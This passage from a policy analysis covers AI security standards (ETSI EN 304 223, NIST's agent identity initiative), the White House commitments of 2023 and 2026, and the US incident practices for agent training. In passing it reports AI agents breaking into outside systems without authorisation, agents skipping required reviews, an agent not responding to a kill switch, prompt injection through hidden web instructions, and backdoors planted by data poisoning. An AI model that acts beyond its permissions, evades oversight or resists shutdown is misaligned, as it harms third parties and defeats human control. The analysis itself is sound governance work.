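ETSI does not inspect companies and cannot fine them. A company that ignores the standard risks, at most, losing customers who want their suppliers to follow it. A contract could add a penalty, as defence contracts did for NIST's SP 800-171. Some respondents to the British consultation wanted the government to promote the code through public purchasing. The government replied that it was working with procurement colleagues to keep policies aligned, but it did not promise to require suppliers to follow the code.

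Other respondents wanted the government to make the security requirements compulsory at once. The government declined, noting that 80% of the 116 people and organisations who answered the question had backed a voluntary code followed by a global standard. This is poor evidence that compulsion was unnecessary, because respondents chose whether to take part, and many were trade or membership bodies, some of whose members would presumably have had to pay for compliance. In the same document, the minister promised a separate law with binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI. By August 2026, the AI minister said only that he might consider a law on testing.

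### Certification and the EU AI Act

There appears to be no recognised certificate for EN 304 223, and no company seems to have publicly claimed to conform to it. This may be because the standard is new. ETSI's companion text on how to assess whether an AI system meets the requirements, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Until there is an agreed method, two auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

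ETSI's earlier security standard for internet-connected consumer devices also has a companion text for assessors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* reports that Germany's information security office has said the companion makes test results comparable. Comparable results would help buyers of AI systems too, even without a formal certificate.

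EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. The European Commission asks a standards body for a harmonised standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal once the body has adopted it. A company that follows the standard can then presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 304 223 went through the procedure for standards that ETSI's own members propose, and the Estonian catalogue does not link it to any directive or regulation.

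JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will support the act. ETSI consulted that committee's experts and has published a comparison of its own work with the act. ETSI says EN 304 223 helps companies meet the act's cybersecurity provisions, especially for high-risk systems. A company that has followed the standard will probably find the legal requirements easier to meet. But ETSI also claims that European Standard status brings "alignment with European legislation", which could lead a hurried buyer to assume that the standard gives legal protection when it does not.

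### Do large firms shape the text, and is the process too slow?

Many people worry that large companies have too much influence over standards, and the EU changed its rules in response. Under its 2022 strategy, only national standards bodies can accept the Commission's requests for standards and adopt the standards that result. According to ECIPE (2023), a think tank that opposed the change, the main motive was a belief that the old process favoured multinationals from outside the EU. Only bodies from the European Economic Area can now vote on these requested standards, so Britain's national body cannot.

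ECIPE's *In Support of Market-Driven Standards* argues that the change could backfire. A small company cannot afford to take part in the work of every national body, while a multinational can. Consulting each country also takes time.

Large firms had opportunities to influence this text. Several contributed to the 2023 guidelines, and the standard refers readers to documents by Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia. The companies' best chance was probably the 2024 consultation, because British officials wrote the code and ETSI barely altered it. At that stage the government weakened the rules on testing and removed fixed time limits from the rules on staff training, and both changes suited developers. But the government attributed the objections on testing only to "some stakeholders", so outsiders cannot tell whether large firms made them. It also tightened other rules, which suggests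 that industry did not get everything it wanted.

Defenders of industry's role usually argue that these firms have knowledge that officials lack. The consultation gives this some support, since respondents supplied examples of real attacks on AI systems and pointed out that one proposed duty to keep users informed would be difficult to meet for open-source software.

Experts can help write a standard without their expertise appearing in it. Only one of the standard's 72 items mentions model weights, and it requires developers to put "proportionate protections in place" where the weights could be confidential. The leading AI companies know a great deal about guarding weights, but the standard lets each company decide what is proportionate. ETSI's separate implementation guide can offer more detail, but a company can conform to the standard without following the guide.

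ETSI completed the technical specification less than eleven weeks after Britain published its code, largely because the government had supplied a finished draft. The national consultation and vote on the European Standard took three months, which seems a short delay for giving more than 30 countries a say. Other stages took up most of the time between the NCSC's guidelines and the European Standard, which was just over two years. The national bodies then had almost ten more months to publish the standard.

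AI changed considerably in that time. The standard's list of defined terms has no entry for AI agents. Its requirement that developers and operators give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems does suit agents well. But an agent can misbehave within its permissions, as HelmGuard's agents did when they skipped required reviews. Somebody has to read the logs to catch that, which the standard recommends but does not require.

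## The US initiative on standards for AI agents: what coordination can achieve

In February 2026 the US institute, then called CAISI, began the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers a subject the ETSI standard barely touches. The initiative is meant to help industry agree on how AI agents identify themselves, connect to other companies' systems and stay secure. It places no duties on developers. The main concern in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* is the commercial risk that the market will fragment and customers will be slow to adopt agents if they are unreliable or cannot work with outside systems.

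NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three parts of the initiative. The first is work on industry standards, in which NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use when drafting new ones. The second is work on open protocols, the shared rules by which programs exchange messages. The National Science Foundation helps pay for their development and security. The third is research into how agents can prove their identity, and security tests whose results buyers could compare.

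### Why agents need shared rules

Suppose a café chain uses an agent to buy paper cups from a supplier's website. Before accepting an order, the supplier needs to know whose agent it is (authentication) and what the chain allows it to buy (authorization). If an order goes wrong, both companies also need a record showing that the agent, not an employee, placed it.

At present the café manager may give the agent her own password. This has "quickly become a common pattern", according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. The supplier then cannot tell the agent from the manager, so if the agent orders 40,000 cups instead of 400, the supplier's records will list the order as hers. She cannot shut the agent out without changing her password. The agent can also do anything else she can do on the site, such as change the delivery address.

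It would be safer for the chain to issue the agent a token, a small signed file that the agent presents with each request. The token could state that the agent works for the café chain, may spend up to $500 on packaging, and loses its authority in an hour. The supplier's website would check the signature, read the limits and refuse the order for 40,000 cups.

This only works if the website can read the token. Both companies need the same file format, permission names and way of checking whether the chain has cancelled the token. Inside one company, the IT department can decide all this alone, but a supplier with 5,000 customers cannot negotiate a separate arrangement with each one.

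Much of the technology for agent identity and authorization already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidate standards and protocols. They include OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and already relies on OAuth. NIST's job is therefore mostly to show how existing standards fit together. Consumers' own agents are harder to handle, because a business has little control over how they identify themselves and may not be able to tell an agent from a person.

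### What NIST asked, and what it has published

When NIST announced the initiative, it already had two requests for comment open. The US institute had issued one in January, on the security of agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concentrates on three kinds of risk that come from the AI model inside the agent:

- attackers may feed the model harmful data, such as instructions hidden in a web page;
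- someone may have planted a backdoor in the model;
- a model that nobody has tampered with may still cause damage, for example by pursuing the wrong goal.

The last of these resembles what HelmGuard found when its own agents skipped required reviews. NIST also asked how far companies had adopted existing security guidelines and what had stopped them. The answers would help NIST because it can only recommend security measures.

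The other request was the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, who work with NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The centre builds example systems from commercial products for companies to copy. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should expire with its task, how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and how to trace its actions back to the person who authorised them. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

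Booth and colleagues limited the first stage of the project to agents used within organisations, where a company can see and control both the agent and the systems it reaches. This is a sensible place for a laboratory to start, but it leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Companies most need a shared standard for these agents, and the hardest part of the café example is when an unfamiliar one arrives at the supplier's website.

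By November 2026 the identity project had published two blog posts. The August post describes bad habits companies are carrying over from older software, including shared passwords, access keys that never expire and overly broad permissions. It also warns against asking a human to approve everything, because people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

The October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), sets out ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and its actions should go into a record it cannot alter. The principles cover consumer agents as well as business ones, so the project's scope has widened since February.

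Another principle is to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. In the café example, the $500 limit should be in the token and not only in the agent's instructions. Then, if a hidden message on a web page led the agent to order too many cups, the supplier's website would still reject any order over the limit.

The closest thing to a finished guideline is a document on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which NIST (2026) completed in September. It would help the café chain stop thieves from using its agent's token, but it was written for tokens in general rather than for agents. As of November, the identity project's main product, a practice guide with example systems built in NIST's laboratory, was still to come, as were the demonstrations that will lead up to it. NIST also planned guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according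 to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early, before such standards influence purchasing requirements and supervisors. That could well happen, given the history of NIST's cybersecurity publications. But a buyer who wanted to include agent identity requirements in a contract in November 2026 could cite only ten general principles, and NIST acknowledged that existing standards and technology did not yet fully meet all of them.

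### The consortium and its zero drafts

According to MeriTalk, NIST also takes advice from its AI consortium, whose more than 280 members include state and local governments, nonprofits, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The group began work in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to include promoting the use of American AI.

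At the time, NIST planned six task groups, none of which dealt specifically with agents. By October there was also a group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, and its members had commented on NIST's incident practices, according to ExecutiveGov.

The consortium is one source of ideas for NIST's "zero drafts" of standards. NIST chooses a topic after taking comments, publishes an outline, and writes and revises a full draft. It submits the result to a private standards body, whose members may change it. Dunietz, in NIST's slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, explains that people kept asking the agency for faster standards and a wider range of expertise in writing them. These are hard to combine, since consulting more people usually takes longer. A zero draft might help because outsiders can comment on it without joining a standards committee, and the committee then starts with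 a nearly complete text, as ETSI's did with the British code.

NIST's own drafts have come slowly. It announced the project in March 2025 and chose two topics, neither of them agent identity: public documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods of testing AI systems. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), appeared sixteen months later, in July 2026, and NIST took comments on it until mid-September. At the end of July, the testing text was still an outline, and NIST had not submitted either text to a standards body.

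The consortium's rules make it hard for members to fill the gap in public records that FedScoop criticised. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may publicly describe the consortium only by using a fixed paragraph that NIST supplies. They may repost NIST's announcements but must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance.

Some of this has an innocent reason, since companies might advertise their membership as a seal of approval if the fixed paragraph did not state that NIST does not endorse members' products. But the rule also prevents members from telling outsiders what NIST has not published. NIST's open consultations are much more transparent than its task groups, where outsiders cannot see what a company's employees argued for. NIST promised to post relevant comments on agent security without redaction, and comments on zero drafts become part of the public record.

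### When a published standard is enough

Suppose the café chain and the supplier must each choose between two identity schemes, A and B. If they choose the same one, the agent can place orders automatically and each firm gains 10. If they choose different ones, staff must place the orders by hand and each firm gains only 2. The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.

| | Supplier chooses A | Supplier chooses B |
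|---|---|---|
| **Chain chooses A** | 10 each | 2 each |
| **Chain chooses B** | 2 each | 10 each |

The firms face a coordination problem because each wants to do what the other does and only needs to know what that will be. If each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, they would match half the time and gain 6 each on average. If NIST recommends A and each firm expects the other to follow, both choose A and gain 10. A firm that switched to B alone would fall from 10 to 2, so nobody needs to inspect the firms or threaten them with a fine.

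Neither firm has to be certain what the other will choose. If the chain thinks the supplier will choose A with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from choosing A and 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from choosing B, so A is better whenever *p* is above one half. To get both firms to choose A, a recommendation from a body they respect only has to convince each that the other will probably choose A.

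Companies now face this kind of choice. SpruceID, a digital identity vendor, asked NIST to compare OAuth permissions with digital credentials that adapt standards such as the one for mobile driving licences. The company has an interest in the answer, but the comparison would be worth making because firms may stay with a common scheme even if it is the worse one. If both firms already use A, neither has a reason to switch to B alone, even if both would gain 12 by using B together.

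A recommendation can also come too late. Suppose the chain has already built A, the supplier has built B, and switching would cost either of them 9. Matching would raise a firm's gain from 2 to 10, an improvement of only 8, so neither will switch. A recommendation that would have settled the matter a year earlier now has no effect. This is a good reason for NIST to work on agent identity while companies are still building their systems, and it makes the slow pace of the zero drafts more worrying.

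### When a recommendation leaves the firm worse off

Suppose NIST recommends that companies have someone read their agents' logs every day and stop any agent that misbehaves. This safeguard costs the café chain 6 and saves it 3 by catching mistaken orders. It also saves outsiders 8, because suppliers no longer ship unwanted goods or repair problems the agent caused on their websites.

The safeguard is worth having, since it costs 6 and prevents losses of 11. But the chain pays the whole 6 and saves only 3, so following the recommendation leaves it 3 worse off. It may understand the advice, agree with it and still decide not to spend the money, because publishing the recommendation does not change what the chain pays or saves.

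An added incentive has to be worth more than 3 to the chain. A large customer could provide one by making the safeguard a condition of its business. Liability could also work. If the chain had to compensate outsiders for half their losses, the safeguard would save it 7 and cost 6. A fine would have to account for the chance of being caught. If inspectors caught only one offender in four, it would have to be more than 12.

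A standards body can still help in two ways. First, it can make the safeguard cheaper. If NIST's practice guide showed companies how to automate most of the log reading, and the cost fell from 6 to 2, the chain would adopt the safeguard for its own benefit. NIST argues similarly that consumers will keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". Second, a guideline can correct a mistake. If bad orders were really costing the chain 7 and it had noticed only 3, better information would be enough to persuade it to adopt the safeguard.

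Companies may all support a standard that each has reason to ignore, so a cost problem is easily mistaken for a coordination problem. Suppose two companies' agents constantly deal with each other, so that each company's safeguard also protects the other company. Each safeguard costs its owner 6, saves its owner 3 and saves the other company 4. If both adopt the safeguard, each is 1 better off than if neither had, so both could sincerely vote for the standard. But a company that then quietly dropped its safeguard would save 6 and lose only 3, so each is tempted to rely on the other's. A unanimous vote in a consortium is therefore weak evidence that members will comply without checks.

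### Which parts of agent security need an added incentive

A standards body can probably settle the technical conventions for agent identity by bringing companies together. These include the format of tokens, the names of permissions, how to cancel a token and how an agent shows whom it represents. A company that departs from the conventions mostly harms itself, because other companies' systems will reject its agents. Companies may still bargain hard over which scheme becomes the standard, since a vendor whose product already uses it will save money.

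A standard can give the token a field for the name of the person who launched the agent, but someone at the café chain has to make sure the name is right, and the supplier bears much of the loss if it is wrong. Testing an agent against hidden instructions, keeping its permissions narrow and reading its logs also cost the owner money, while part of the benefit goes to others. Companies will pay for some of this anyway, because an agent can delete its owner's data too, but they will probably pay for less than outsiders would want.

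Suppliers can provide some of the missing incentive. A supplier's website could refuse any agent whose token has no spending limit or lasts longer than an hour, and the café chain would have to comply to buy its cups. But this works only for safeguards the supplier can see, such as a token's expiry time. The supplier cannot see whether anyone reads the chain's logs, so it would need a contract that allowed audits or made the chain pay for its agent's mistakes. A supplier that fears losing sales to a less demanding rival may not insist on either.

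Even a supplier that sets strict conditions for a developer can protect only itself. If an agent broke out of a developer's test and attacked a company that had never dealt with that developer, the company would have had no chance to set conditions.

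## Company security promises to the White House, 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies gave the White House a list of voluntary promises about safety, security and public trust. Nine more had joined by July 2024. In September 2026 six companies signed a second, much shorter document with President Trump. The companies made these promises to the public, including people who are not their customers and so cannot set conditions in a contract. No agency is responsible for checking whether the companies keep their promises.

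### The security promises of 2023

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight others signed in September 2023, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. Two of the eight commitments concern the security of the companies' own systems:

- Companies would protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models through cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders, and limits on which staff can reach the weights.
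- Companies would encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying bounties.

The commitment to protect model weights reflected a fear of foreign theft. Officials including Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The government had already briefed the companies on the threat.

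The July text covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so it would not have applied to a company that never built such a model. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's best existing model. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the promises.

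### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, drawing on the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had itself published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

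The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

The result for model weights was much worse, at 17%. Each company could earn one point for having cybersecurity practices for its weights, one for having a programme to detect insider threats, and one for limiting access to the staff who needed it. The 17% works out to eight of the 48 points available to the 16 companies. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned eight of their 15 possible points.

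Some of the zeros mean little because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, several signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The researchers recommend that future commitments name the companies, or the part of the industry, to which each promise applies.

### What a score of zero can hide

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company that keeps its weights on isolated machines and closely monitors who opens them would score zero if it published nothing because the details might help a thief. It would get the same score as a company that leaves its weights on an ordinary server and also publishes nothing.

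The companies had not promised to publish this information either. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to disclose anything, and it covered matters such as a model's abilities and limitations. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security than for most of the other subjects, so the score for weights probably understates what companies were doing more than any other score does. But a company can state that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to get past it, and five of the signatories did publish something.

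The scores can also be too high, because they were based on documents rather than inspections, and a company may overstate its security, as the defence contractor MORSECORP did.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. Weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and a company would guard them to some extent even if the White House hadn't asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, signatories publish what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

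After the cut-off, around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI issued their own, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Scoring the companies again with these documents might turn some of the zeros into points, but the scores would still depend on what companies chose to write about themselves.

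### A promise that named no level of protection

The promise on model weights did not say whom the weights had to be safe from, and a password and a guarded vault are both security measures. Even an inspector with full access would therefore have struggled to decide whether a company had kept the promise.

RAND, an American research organisation, offered a way to be more precise in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It describes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the company could probably keep out:

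1. amateurs;
2. skilled individuals looking for easy targets;
3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. routine operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies;
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

A company at security level 2 could reasonably claim to have kept the 2023 promise. But the officials who wanted the promise were worried about China, and defending against China would require level 4 or 5. If each signatory had named the level it planned to reach, the public would at least have known how far those plans fell short of that requirement.

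The upper levels would still be hard to verify, because few testers outside the intelligence agencies can imitate an attack by a determined state. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that teams from those agencies try to break into AI companies' infrastructure. They note that companies have only partly implemented the protections RAND described.

Banerjee and Aarne also want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical guidance for every stage of an AI system's life. These would go beyond RAND's scale, because they are mainly concerned with tampering, for which they say nobody has yet defined security levels. An attacker can tamper with a model by poisoning its training data, even if the company has made the model's weights almost impossible to steal. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data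 were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

A voluntary NIST standard with numbered levels would still be useful. A developer could state its level publicly, and a government department could require level 4 in a contract. The developer would then risk a False Claims Act case if it lied about its level when billing the government.

But companies without such a contract would still choose their own level, and most of the harm from a theft might fall on others. If a foreign government stole a model and used it for cyberattacks, the developer would lose some of its lead over competitors, while the victims of the attacks would suffer the rest of the harm. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it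 to private business decisions. Their argument is strongest for levels 4 and 5, which a company has little commercial reason to pay for.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The second set of promises followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page document with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

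Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the document's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The "joint commitment" that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed in October is therefore the same accord, not a later agreement.

The text sets out four layers of controls and audits, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes in detail:

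- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on the findings.

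This arrangement is sensible. If engineers switched off a monitoring tool because it slowed down training, the internal team should notice. If the team kept quiet, the auditor could still find out and tell directors who do not answer to the head of engineering.

It barely addresses theft, however. None of the four layers, as reported, mentions model weights or rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, the two security promises from 2023. An auditor might look at weight security if the company chose to include it among the controls. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, likewise complains that the accord as a whole lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

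The accord also carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results of their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. If a company withheld a damning audit, the public might never know. By contrast, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest eurozone banks, gave them until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS adds.

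The accord's wording is also weak. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* quotes the main sentence as "we believe each company *should* implement" the four layers. Connor Martin, who wrote the article and negotiated binding security agreements with companies while at the Treasury Department, says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such a statement false. He found "will" only in the promise to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices.

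Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* paraphrases the ending differently, saying that the signatories also committed their companies to adopting the framework whether or not it becomes law. If that is right, the companies promised more than Martin describes. Neither account mentions a deadline for a company to have its auditor or its committee, and both say the text creates no legal duty.

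Several executives attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two executives from Palantir. All three companies had signed the 2023 commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The document allows that its measures may one day become laws or regulations.

### Will companies keep promises that cost them money?

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute defends the accord as a form of self-regulation and calls it "in many ways a positive step". He values the flexibility it gives companies to change their controls as the technology changes and to choose their own auditors. He also points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act against a company that broke a public promise. But he writes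 as if companies "must" adopt measures where the accord uses "should", and he has doubts about how long the arrangement will last.

Some evidence supports him. A company can rewrite its own controls in a week, far faster than ETSI or NIST can produce a standard. The 2023 scores also show that companies keep some voluntary promises; for six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI paused testing in September 2026 after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch". No American law appears to have required the pause.

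The main argument against self-regulation is that competition weakens companies' promises. Martin thinks companies will move money and staff into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on making models more capable. He cites Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company losing money at that rate is under great pressure to spend on what its customers will pay for, but the figures don't show that Anthropic broke a promise because of that pressure.

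The low score for weights fits Martin's argument. Customers can see whether a company labels AI-generated images, but not whether it monitors its staff for spies, so companies can easily cut security spending unnoticed. However, the scores would be the same if companies were spending heavily on security without disclosing it.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act and the UK institute, and judges AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. As he acknowledges, this is one analyst's judgement, made with a framework he developed himself.

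Companies could relieve the pressure by agreeing to spend more on safety or to slow down, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei has asked the government to waive those restrictions for work on safety, and Martin thinks companies could read Trump's signature on the accord as a sign that enforcers would not challenge such agreements. Companies that relied on that sign would be taking a risk, because Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chair, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

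Companies seem most likely to keep promises when outsiders can see the result. OpenAI paused its testing after a series of embarrassing incidents made the whole industry front-page news. A company that quietly postponed an upgrade to its insider-threat programme would face no such attention unless someone stole its model weights.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a person acting reasonably about a matter important to that person's decision. Courts have accepted that half-truths and implied claims can be deceptive, according to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*.

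The FTC has used this power in a security case before. In 2010 it accused Twitter of misleading users about how well the company protected their information, after intruders had gained administrative control of the service. Twitter accepted an order but paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million for violating the order.

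In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on how Section 5 applies to AI, but it concerns companies that secretly distort their systems' answers. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that it would not be binding. Applying Section 5 to the White House promises would mean relying on the general test, and the result would depend on what exactly the company had said:

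| Public statement | Could the FTC show that it was false? |
|---|---|
| "We believe each company should have an outside auditor." | Hardly ever, since it states an opinion |
| "We invest in protecting our model weights." | Only if the company did almost nothing |
| "An independent auditor tested our controls in March." | Yes, if no such test took place |
| "Our weights are protected to RAND level 4." | Yes, if the company had skipped the main measures for that level |

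The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. A hospital choosing an AI supplier may care a lot whether an auditor has tested the supplier's controls. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework probably does not care who could steal the model, even though a theft might harm many other people.

This gives companies an incentive to be vague. The more precise a promise is, the easier it is for customers to rely on and for the FTC to disprove. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to say "should" and leave out the level of protection. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be specific and open to public verification, but companies may decline to make such commitments if they remain voluntary.

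The day after the signing, Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported that the FTC was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that the investigation could turn the companies' voluntary safety statements into evidence. Brinsa is a consultant with no inside knowledge of the FTC's plans, but the idea is plausible. During an investigation, the FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, which neither NIST nor the UK institute can do. If it asked the right questions, it could find out which of the companies that scored zero on model weights had been protecting them.

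## The US incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The practices cover incidents in which a company's own agent does something nobody told it to do. Johnson (2026), *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the government's most detailed security guidance so far on the environments where developers test their models.

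In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems without authorisation during tests or training. These systems included Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The co-founder's own count is over 80. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands over the summer. Nobody has a reliable total, partly because a company can count only the incidents it has noticed.

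The government had begun work on the subject before the companies disclosed any of this. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for AI to be included in existing incident response plans. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, reminded a NIST workshop of this on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people took part, and the practices followed five months later.

### Ten practices in five stages

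NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) groups the practices by the stages of managing an incident:

| Stage | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and protect the monitoring |
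| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, namely the frontier developers and the specialist firms that test for them. Companies that only use such agents may also apply the practices. CISA is particularly concerned about unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

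The Mitiga co-founder objects that this audience leaves out the victims. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian agency behind the Medicare portal was training or evaluating an agent when one reached its systems. The complaint is fair as far as guidance is concerned, since the practices offer little to an organisation that wants to protect itself from other people's agents. Practices 8 to 10 do serve victims, but only if the developer chooses to follow them.

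### What counts as an incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits may define the task or keep humans in charge of it, and they may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

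A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, if staff discover halfway through a test that the agent has had access to a real bank account, that is a near-miss even if the agent never touched the money.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. The same event can be both:

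| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies customer records from a developer's server | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's system, though nobody told it to | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent leaks records because an attacker hid instructions in a web page | No | Yes |

Excluding attacks like the one in the last row is a blind spot, according to the Mitiga co-founder. A customer whose records leak will hardly care whether the agent acted on its own or an attacker misled it, but the developer has to fix different things in each case, and older security guidance already deals with attackers. A more practical problem is that the company may have to investigate before it knows whether anyone planted an instruction, and a company reluctant to report could use this as a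 reason to wait.

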